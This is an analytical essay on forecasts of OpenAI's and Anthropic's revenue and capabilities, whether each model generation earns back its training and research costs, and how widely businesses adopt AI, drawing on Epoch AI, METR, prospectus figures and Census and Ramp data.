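The simplest method fits an exponential curve to past revenue and assumes that revenue will keep multiplying by the same factor each year. In early 2026 Epoch AI did this for OpenAI and Anthropic, using data from the point at which each first reported $1 billion in annualized revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown about 10-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold, so Anthropic was gaining by a factor of about 2.9 a year. OpenAI began 2026 with a run rate 2.3 times Anthropic's. At those rates, Anthropic would catch up in about 0.8 years (ln 2.3 ÷ ln 2.9), or in October 2026. Epoch AI's fitted curves don't exactly match the run rates at the start of 2026, and they crossed in August at about $43 billion. The 90% interval for the crossing date ran from February 2026 to April 2027.

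That interval reflects only the noise in the data, not the chance that the trend itself will change, as every such trend eventually must. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) "recklessly" extended several of these trends. If they continued, Anthropic would have received $520 trillion from investors by 2033, slightly more than all the wealth in the world, and OpenAI would employ 32 billion people by 2047.

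Company budgets use information that outsiders lack, such as contracts under negotiation and planned price changes. But companies also have reasons to skew them in either direction, because a cautious budget is easy to beat and an optimistic projection helps to raise money. According to investor reports that Epoch AI cited, Anthropic planned for at most 4-fold growth in 2026 and OpenAI for about 2.2-fold.

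Another method is to look at how fast earlier companies grew from the same size. Facebook grew unusually fast, and its annual revenue still took seven years to rise from $12.5 billion in 2014 to $118 billion in 2021. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in the first ten months of 2026. The method assumes that whatever slowed earlier companies will slow AI labs at about the same size, and it has so far failed badly for Anthropic.

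Combining many people's guesses in a survey doesn't cancel out their errors if everyone starts from the same wrong number. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI a year later. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

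On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Traders lose money on careless guesses, but someone still has to establish what happened. A market on OpenAI's run rate for September 2026 might have paid out based on the $70 billion that newspapers first reported, before the $50 billion figure emerged.

### Revenue forecasts and results

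Several other forecasts are specific enough to score. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, projected the leading lab's revenue over time, and the AI Futures Project checked that projection in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In December 2025 Amodei told *Fortune* that "maybe even the most likely world" was one in which Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's within a year (Garfinkle, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, 2026). The journalist Timothy B. Lee predicted both labs' 2026 revenue, according to the newsletter *AI Forecasting*.

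OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). That implies an earlier forecast of about $25 billion.

| Made | Forecast | Result so far | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2024 | AI Digest survey: three labs at a combined $16 billion run rate by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Far too low |
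| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: leading lab at $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly low |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: leading lab at $55 billion by the end of 2026 | $81 billion on October 31 | Too low |
| By autumn 2025 | Anthropic: revenue of $12 billion in 2027, or up to $34.5 billion if things went well | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | Far too low |
| December 2025 | Amodei: Anthropic probably passes OpenAI within a year | Ahead by about April 2026 | Right |
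| Around the start of 2026 | Lee: $15 billion for Anthropic in 2026 | $33.2 billion in nine months | Far too low |
| Around the start of 2026 | Lee: $30 billion for OpenAI in 2026 | OpenAI expects about $35 billion | Slightly low |
| Early 2026 | Epoch AI's trend: Anthropic grows 10-fold a year | 9-fold in ten months | Slightly low |
| Early 2026 | Epoch AI's trend: OpenAI grows 3.4-fold a year | 2.4-fold in eleven months | Too high |
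| Early 2026 | Epoch AI's trend: the two cross in August 2026 | About April | Four months late |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic's plan: at most 4-fold growth in 2026 | 9-fold in ten months | Far too low |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI's plan: 2.2-fold growth in 2026 | 2.4-fold in eleven months | Slightly low |
| Date not reported | OpenAI: cash burn of about $25 billion in 2026 | OpenAI expects $45 billion | Far too low |

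Epoch AI called extrapolating the trend an "aggressive" way to forecast revenue, but the method still underestimated Anthropic's revenue. Epoch AI had also noticed signs that after July 2025 Anthropic's growth slowed to 7-fold a year. A curve that included this slowdown fit the data moderately better but gave a worse forecast, putting the crossover in December 2026, about eight months late. Coding agents took off just after the slowdown appeared, which could not have been predicted from the revenue data.

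The crossover date also depends on the accounting method. By Anthropic's method, the two labs were almost level at the end of September, so Anthropic may have taken the lead after April, or taken it then and nearly lost it by September. Amodei's forecast looks right either way. Anthropic booked $17.0 billion in the third quarter, while OpenAI reportedly booked $10 billion, or perhaps $14 billion if we scale that figure up in the same proportion as its run rate.

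OpenAI's cash overrun probably came from higher costs, because its revenue grew slightly faster than planned. The Information's sources said OpenAI's spending sped up sharply in the second half of the year. A lab can therefore beat its revenue plan and still end the year further from covering its costs.

### Capability forecasts and results

Many capability forecasts use METR's "time horizon". METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length, in human time, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. A stricter version uses 80%. METR originally found that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. By early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

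In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that AI models would reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of about five hours. Less than two months later, she judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

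A year-end forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" with strong track records, was nearly met even faster. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11. When it opened, the best 80% horizon was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

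| Made | Forecast | Result so far | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2024 | AI Digest survey, for the end of 2025: | | |
| | 88% on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 80.9% | Too high |
| | 40% on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40.7% | Right |
| | 60% on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 72.6% | Too low |
| | 62% on Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 82% | Far too low |
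| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| January 2026 | Cotra: 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by early March | Probably too low |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel: 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8 | Probably too low |

*AI 2027* is harder to score because it contains many predictions and its authors grade themselves. In February 2026 they found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. In August the AI Futures Project raised that estimate to 70–90%. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

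Some of these grades depend on which version of the forecast is used. Coding time horizons grew at the pace predicted by a central run of the model behind *AI 2027*, but only two-thirds as fast as the scenario's published curve, which contained an error. Among its qualitative predictions, *AI 2027* anticipated the rise of coding agents well, but incorrectly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

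The time horizons are imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to test it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that reasonable changes to the analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a consistent error in the human completion times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may also not represent the same amount of progress each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of 228 tasks, concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

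*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest results, including some on longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

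Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 27 hours on METR-style tasks in September. Data from inside OpenAI and Google implied horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google on the companies' own work. This gap is a problem for anyone forecasting revenue from time horizons, since customers' work is often open-ended.

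### Whether the errors run one way

Almost all the revenue forecasts were too low, and the main exception is OpenAI's growth trend. But the low forecasts may all reflect the same mistake. The forecasts for 2026 were all made before most of the surge in coding agents, so anyone who underestimated that surge would have underestimated Anthropic's revenue, whatever method they used. If coding agents have a disappointing year, the next forecasts could be too high.

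Capability forecasts have erred in both directions, and forecasters have revised them in response. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder, an AI that a lab would rather keep than its human programmers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. Over a longer period, forecasts have mostly moved earlier. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* puts the median expert forecast for human-level AI at roughly 2060 six years ago and roughly 2033 now, though definitions vary.

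Forecasting capability well hasn't helped people much in forecasting revenue. AI Digest's respondents did well on most benchmarks but predicted barely half of the actual revenue. Cotra, who came third of the 421 respondents, wrote in a post for Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue. *AI 2027* also forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified and slightly too little revenue for 2025.

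Epoch AI found that the revenue error arose mostly because respondents underestimated growth, rather than because the survey used an outdated starting figure. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year. Even tripling from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, compared with the actual $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030 did about as well across the survey as those who expected it later.

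Patel observed that models become more impressive as fast as optimists expect, but more useful only as fast as skeptics expect. Revenue beat both groups' forecasts, so Epoch AI thinks it may be a counterexample. This is some evidence for Amodei's side of the argument, though revenue can overstate usefulness because customers also pay for experiments that fail.

### What two or three years of data can show

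Epoch AI's exponential curves explain 98% of the past variation in Anthropic's revenue and 99% in OpenAI's. But Anthropic had reached $1 billion only around the start of 2025, so its curve rested on roughly a year of data. Early in its growth, a company whose revenue will level off looks almost the same as one that will grow exponentially for much longer. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a company whose revenue has just grown about tenfold to $10 billion.

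| | Exponential growth | S-curve with a $500 billion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | $1.00 billion | $1.02 billion |
| This year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Next year | $100 billion | $85 billion |
| In two years | $1,000 billion | $336 billion |

The two curves differ by 2% for last year, less than the usual error in a press report of revenue, but in two years they differ by a factor of three. More frequent data wouldn't help much to distinguish them, because each month's revenue comes mostly from the same customers as the month before. Forecasters would learn more from a second large market, in which AI sales took off separately from coding, than from another year of Anthropic's run rates.

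Longer forecasting records exist, but none covers only revenue. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. It's hard to say whether that is a good score without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

### Forecasts for 2027

OpenAI expects its revenue to triple from about $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, according to The Information and the *Financial Times*, as cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). In 2025 OpenAI projected revenue of $100–125 billion for 2029, so it now expects to reach that level about two years earlier.

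The $35 billion figure is consistent with reports that OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn. OpenAI's reported growth rates imply revenue of about $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion in the first three quarters. A $50 billion annual run rate would add $12.5 billion in the fourth, bringing the year's total to about $35 billion.

If OpenAI starts 2027 at the same $50 billion run rate, tripling its annual revenue to $105 billion would require the run rate to grow about 3.8-fold during the year, to roughly $190 billion by December. It grew 2.4-fold in the first eleven months of 2026. With steady growth, meeting the target would mean booking about $36 billion in the first half and passing a run rate of $95 billion by the end of June. The target is somewhat easier if the $50 billion leaves out advertising. OpenAI also expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, but an overrun like the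 one in 2026 would bring that to $72 billion.

The two labs' combined revenue would have to grow at a rate of nearly threefold a year from October 2026 to reach $300 billion by August 2027. You and Bye think that at that level AI would become a trillion-dollar industry even without better models. Epoch AI's old 10-fold trend would take Anthropic's revenue alone to about $900 billion by the end of 2027.

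The capability forecasts predict when an AI will arrive that a lab would choose over the best human researchers. Lifland and colleagues' adjusted model gives a median date of February 2027, and their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. If such an AI arrives and OpenAI still falls far short of its $105 billion target, Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption will look much stronger. If OpenAI meets the target without such an AI, the labs may not need automated research to pay for their next few years of computing.

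## Whether a model earns back what it costs

OpenAI expects to triple its revenue in 2027 and still burn another $40 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both defend such losses by arguing that each model earns more than it cost to develop, and that the company loses money only because it is already paying for a larger successor. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 fit this argument well, but the figures available for OpenAI so far do not.

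### Three models

Amodei gives the example of a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 and then brought in $200 million. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes him explaining that this model would be profitable if it were a separate company. But while the lab collects that revenue, it is also "founding another company that's much more expensive", and its accounts combine the results of both.

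The table extends the idea to three models, with invented figures. Model A costs $1 billion to train, Model B $3 billion and Model C $9 billion. The lab trains each model in one year and sells it the next. After paying for the compute that serves customers, the lab earns twice what each model cost to train. The example ignores salaries and other expenses.

| Year | What the lab does | Training costs keep tripling | Costs level off after Model C | Costs level off, but each model sells for half as long |
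|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trains A | −$1 billion | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | Sells A, trains B | 2 − 3 = −$1 billion | 2 − 3 = −$1 billion | 1 − 3 = −$2 billion |
| 3 | Sells B, trains C | 6 − 9 = −$3 billion | 6 − 9 = −$3 billion | 3 − 9 = −$6 billion |
| 4 | Sells C, trains a successor | 18 − 27 = −$9 billion | 18 − 9 = +$9 billion | 9 − 9 = 0 |

If training costs keep tripling, the lab's losses grow even though every model earns twice what it cost to train. If the lab stops raising its budget after Model C, it makes $9 billion in the fourth year, which more than repays the $5 billion it lost in the first three. In the last column, a rival releases a better model after six months, so each model only recovers its training cost. Holding the budget flat then lets the lab break even, but it never recovers the $9 billion it has already lost.

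The lab's profit in any year is (r − g) × C, where C is the training cost of the model on sale, r is what that model earns for each dollar of training, and g is the cost of training its successor as a multiple of C. If r is 2, the lab loses money when training costs triple from one model to the next, breaks even when they double, and makes a profit when they grow by less.

Levelling off spending helps a lab less than the table suggests, because a lab that freezes its budget while its rivals keep spending will soon have the second-best model, and its models will then sell for a shorter time. The newest model is also always the biggest bet. If Model C found no customers, the lab would lose $9 billion on it, more than twice its combined profit of $4 billion on Models A and B.

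### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's figures cover the whole company, so they can't show what any one model earned. They can show whether revenue covers all of the company's compute costs, including those of training models it hasn't begun to sell. This is a harder test than whether one model earns back what it cost. Revenue fell short of compute costs throughout 2025 and has covered them in every quarter since.

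| Quarter | Revenue | Compute | Compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | 0.40 |
| Second, 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.57 |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.67 or 0.69 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.4 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | about 1.7 |

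The rows for early 2025 use ratios and growth rates from a newsletter by Michael Parekh (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. For the last quarter of 2025, Tully gives both 67 cents of revenue per dollar of compute and a ratio of 0.69, a difference too small to matter here. The latest compute figure is from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

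In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute costs by $6.0 billion. Salaries, selling costs and other expenses came to about $5.0 billion, leaving an operating profit of $974 million. Anthropic's IPO website highlights a more than fourfold gain in compute efficiency, but this efficiency ratio fell between the second quarter and the third, when the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

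The $5.0 billion of compute that Anthropic rented at short notice explains much of the fall. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Only the premium over the normal price is a one-off cost, because Anthropic would have had to pay the normal price anyway. If the premium was 50%, which is a guess, the normal price would have been $3.3 billion. Paying that would have turned the operating loss into a profit of about $1.1 billion and kept compute efficiency close to 2.1.

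Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, even though it made a small operating loss. This is partly because it pays staff partly in shares, which counts as an expense but uses no cash. A year earlier, according to Parekh, the company had burned $1.5 billion in six months. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has spent very little of its investors' money. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion and still held about $131 billion. However, most of the payments for its future compute are not yet due.

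### What the 85% margin leaves out

The prospectus also produced a much more flattering figure, an 85% margin, which Palazzolo reported for The Information in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* about two days after Anthropic filed. This must be a gross margin, because the company as a whole was close to breaking even. It also agrees with *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), which reported that less than a third of the compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. That implies a gross margin of at least 82%.

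The table applies the 85% to the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.286 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

| For every $100 of revenue | Anthropic spent |
|---|---|
| Compute to serve customers | $15 |
| All other compute, mostly for research and training | $40 |
| Everything else, including salaries and cloud platforms' fees | $49 |
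| **Total** | **$104** |

The 85% margin reflects only the first $15. It leaves out research, training, salaries and the cloud platforms' cut, and possibly the cost of serving people who use Claude for free.

The margin still suggests that Anthropic could make a great deal of money from its current models if it could safely stop developing new ones, and Amodei's argument depends on this.

Anthropic's gross margin also rose fast. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) note that in December 2025 Anthropic projected a gross margin of about 40%. A rise from 40% to 85% means the cost of serving each dollar of revenue fell from 60 cents to 15. Much of the improvement is probably real, because compute efficiency tripled over roughly the same period, but the two margins may not include the same costs.

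### GPT-5's four months

In an analysis mainly about OpenAI, Epoch AI tried to work out whether one generation of models paid for itself. OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, so Sevilla and colleagues counted all of the company's sales while GPT-5 was its flagship, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. They revised their estimates in March 2026 after feedback from people familiar with the matter.

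| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference for paying and free users | $4 billion |
| **Gross profit** | **$2 billion** |
| Staff who run and sell the models | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| **Left to pay for research and development** | **about zero** |

They assumed that OpenAI's revenue grew steadily from its first billion-dollar month, in July, to about $1.7 billion a month at the end of the year. To estimate inference spending, they started with a press report that OpenAI had 33% of its 2025 revenue left after paying for inference. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that implies inference spending of about $8.8 billion for the year, and they assigned GPT-5 a share in proportion to its sales. They attributed 40% of staff pay to running the models because about 40% of compute went to inference,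 a choice that is one of the biggest uncertainties in the estimate.

They then had to decide which research to charge to GPT-5. They counted only the four months between the release of o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and the release of GPT-5, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development. GPT-5 therefore earned back about 40 cents for each dollar of that spending, before OpenAI paid its other operating costs or gave Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under their agreement. At the same rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to recover the $5 billion, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

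The result doesn't depend much on the exact margin. At the top of Epoch AI's range, 45%, gross profit would be $2.7 billion. Leaving out the cost of serving free users, who used 40–50% of OpenAI's inference compute, would raise it to roughly $4 billion, still less than the cost of research.

The $5 billion is easier to question. It covers all the research OpenAI did in those months, and some of that must have been for later models or for products such as its video generator. But it leaves out the earlier work on reasoning that made GPT-5 possible. Sevilla and colleagues accept that the research will also help GPT-6, and they think AI companies could well become profitable.

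Anthropic does much better on a similar calculation. At an 85% margin, its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was about $13.8 billion. It spent about $3 billion on compute of all kinds in the last quarter of 2025. Even if the third quarter cost as much, it spent only about $6 billion on compute in the second half of that year. Subtracting its $8.0 billion of other expenses, including researchers' pay, from its gross profit leaves $5.8 billion, almost enough to cover that compute.

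This is good evidence that Anthropic's recent models earned back what they cost. But it covers the six months when sales of coding agents grew very rapidly, and the next generation of models will cost much more.

### Where OpenAI's money goes

The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic grew during 2026. Dina cites the *Financial Times* for OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss, which was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding. The table's figures for OpenAI come from press reports that rely largely on unnamed sources.

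| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.567 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Operating costs | $17.5 billion | about $23.5 billion |
| Costs per dollar of revenue | $1.03 | $2.35 |

Accounting differences explain little of this. If OpenAI booked cloud sales as Anthropic does, its revenue and costs would rise equally and its loss would not change. The $13.5 billion also excludes charges for changes in the value of financing agreements, which *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts at about $40 billion in OpenAI's accounts.

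No public breakdown of the third-quarter loss exists, but a rough one is possible for 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's costs at $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft. That total matches the loss of $1.60 per dollar of revenue in the company's leaked 2025 accounts. The other figures come from Epoch AI's analysis and the press reports it cites.

| OpenAI in 2025 | Approximate cost |
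|---|---|
| Serving paying users | $4.5 billion |
| Serving free users | $4 billion |
| Research and development | $15 billion |
| Everything else | $10.5 billion |
| **Total** | **$34 billion** |

OpenAI lost about $21 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. Without free users, it would have lost $17 billion. If it also hadn't awarded its staff $6 billion in shares, it would still have lost about $11 billion. Research was by far the largest cost, and some of the share pay went to researchers.

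Free users explain why OpenAI's gross margin looks so poor. It was 33% in 2025, but would have been about 66% counting only the cost of serving paying users. Free users may also start to bring in revenue. In January, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that advertising could generate $2–15 billion a year without any growth in users.

Stock compensation can't account for most of the loss in 2026 either. It uses no cash, and OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion over the year, an average of more than $11 billion a quarter. Some of that money may go toward equipment, which affects operating results only gradually, but most of the loss must be actual spending.

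So OpenAI mainly loses money on research, which is the kind of loss Amodei's argument is meant to excuse. Whether the argument holds for OpenAI depends on what the research earns later. Uber, the usual example of a company that lost money for years before it became profitable, accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years. OpenAI expects to burn more than that in 2026 alone. In a July presentation that the *Financial Times* reported, it forecast a cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. In the three-model example, OpenAI plans to stay in the tripling column for some time.

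### Better methods make everyone's training cheaper

Both labs' prospects depend on how quickly the cost of developing a model rises. Models have become more capable through better hardware, larger budgets and algorithmic progress, meaning better model designs, training methods and data that achieve the same ability with less compute. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, thinks algorithmic progress has contributed the most in recent years.

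Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to figures that outsiders have to estimate. He wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the most capable available at release, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. Public estimates had typically been too high. His article is about measures that could help labs slow down together, but it is also relevant to costs.

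An older Nvidia chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for roughly $2 an hour. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent around $6.5 billion on compute that wasn't used to serve customers, enough for more than 45 such runs. Most of that money presumably went on experiments and other research rather than on the final training of the models the company released.

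A model that costs $140 million to train and brings in billions looks obviously profitable only because the calculation leaves out the cost of the experiments that showed how to train it. It is fairer to compare revenue with all research spending, as Epoch AI's study of GPT-5 does.

Algorithmic progress hasn't reduced the labs' bills, because they use the savings to do more research. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, less than it now spends in a typical week. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

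Customers also get part of the benefit. Claude Opus 5.5 cut their cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to the prospectus, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). A customer who switches has to give Claude two-thirds more work for Anthropic to earn the same revenue. Anthropic's margin shrinks unless its own cost per task falls by about as much as the price.

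Rivals benefit because methods are hard to keep secret. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and competitors can study a model once it is on sale. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a rival could match Model C one year after it appeared for $3 billion, or two years after for $1 billion. It might need even less, because a follower can skip many of the experiments that failed. The rival could then make a profit at prices too low to repay the original $9 billion.

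Small rivals may gain less than large ones from copying a frontier lab's techniques. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements work better in larger training runs. In an example with made-up numbers, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A startup that copied the technique would save little. OpenAI and Google train at about the same scale as Anthropic, so they would get nearly the full benefit, and they are the rivals most likely to shorten the time a Claude model can earn revenue.

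### Accounts by generation

Outsiders could settle most of this if each lab published its quarterly research spending, the quarterly revenue from each generation of its models, and the cost of serving paying and free users. Many experiments contribute to several models, so the best comparison would be by year. For example, the lifetime gross profit of the models released in 2026 could be compared with the lab's total research spending in 2025.

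Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Regular reports would show how much compute goes to research and how much to customers, but not what each generation of models earns. OpenAI will have to publish audited accounts before it can list its shares. Those accounts will replace the press reports, but they won't necessarily show whether GPT-6 earned back a larger share of its cost than GPT-5, which earned back 40 cents on the dollar.

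## How quickly businesses adopt AI, and what they gain

Whether the next models earn back their cost depends mostly on how much businesses will pay to use them. About a quarter of American employers now use AI, and the share is rising steadily. But few of these employers have reorganized their work around AI, and a small fraction of them do most of the spending. Workers say AI saves them time, though economists have found only faint signs of this in national productivity figures.

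### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys employers every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. According to Kent Applied's tabulation, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 17.3% said yes in mid-November 2025, 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% on November 1.

Other counts are much higher. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 85,000 American businesses, checks each month which of them paid for AI. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* comes from a survey of workers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey by the Atlanta Fed, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) includes one by the consultancy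 McKinsey.

| Who was counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US employers that used AI (Census Bureau) | November 1, 2026 | 25.0% |
| US workers who use generative AI in their jobs (FRED) | Second quarter of 2026 | 45.2% |
| Businesses on Ramp that paid for AI | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Firms in four countries that use AI (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| US workers whose employer uses AI (Atlanta Fed) | November 2025 | about 78% |
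| Organizations that regularly use AI (McKinsey) | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% |

Firm size explains much of the disagreement between estimates of AI adoption. Companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers, according to Allen. If 60% of those companies and 20% of smaller ones used AI, only 20.4% of firms would use it, but 42% of workers would have an employer that did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Census Bureau data for the winter of 2025–26, weighting firms by their number of employees raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%.

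The share of businesses that report using AI also depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so a shop that used ChatGPT to write its advertisements might have answered no. When the Bureau asked about any business function instead, the share rose from about 10% to 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share barely moved, so the new wording doesn't seem to have confused many businesses.

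The surveys also differ in who answers them. Some employees use AI without their employer having formally adopted it, and about a tenth of the businesses in the Census survey don't know whether they use it. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp's data exclude free tools and personal accounts, but its customers probably buy more software than the average business.

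Allen considers the Census survey the best estimate of how many businesses use AI. But it is a poor guide to the labs' revenue, because a five-person firm counts as much as Walmart.

### How much they spend

The median business on Ramp that pays for AI spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Firms in the top 10% spent $801 per employee, and those in the top 1% spent $10,200, more than 600 times the median. The top 1% account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses in Ramp's data.

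Revenue therefore depends heavily on a few customers. If the top 1% kept their spending flat, the other 99% would have to spend eleven times as much for total spending to triple. Most of the top spenders are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital, so a sharp fall in venture funding could make many of them cut back at once.

Anthropic's revenue is similarly concentrated. In the year to September 30, its quarterly revenue and its number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year both grew about twelvefold. Tully puts the number of those customers at 11,900. The share of American employers using AI rose by only about 40% in eleven months, so most of the new revenue must have come from businesses that spend heavily.

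Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, mostly because of coding agents. These teams now spend less than they did in the summer. Customer support is the first department outside engineering to become a large buyer, and its share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

Ramp's customers spent only 1.65% more on AI in October than in September, while Anthropic's run rate rose 14%. Ramp's data is probably the worse guide to Anthropic's sales, because its sample is American and may miss some Claude usage that businesses pay for through their cloud bills. Ramp's figures are also inconsistent. Kharazian reports that spending on Anthropic's tokens rose 0.5% in October, but the weekly figures on Ramp's dashboard imply a 28% rise between late September and late October.

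### How far work has changed

Census Bureau data show that 57% of businesses that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds use it only to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that have replaced any tasks with AI, 71% have replaced only a small number, according to Bonney and colleagues.

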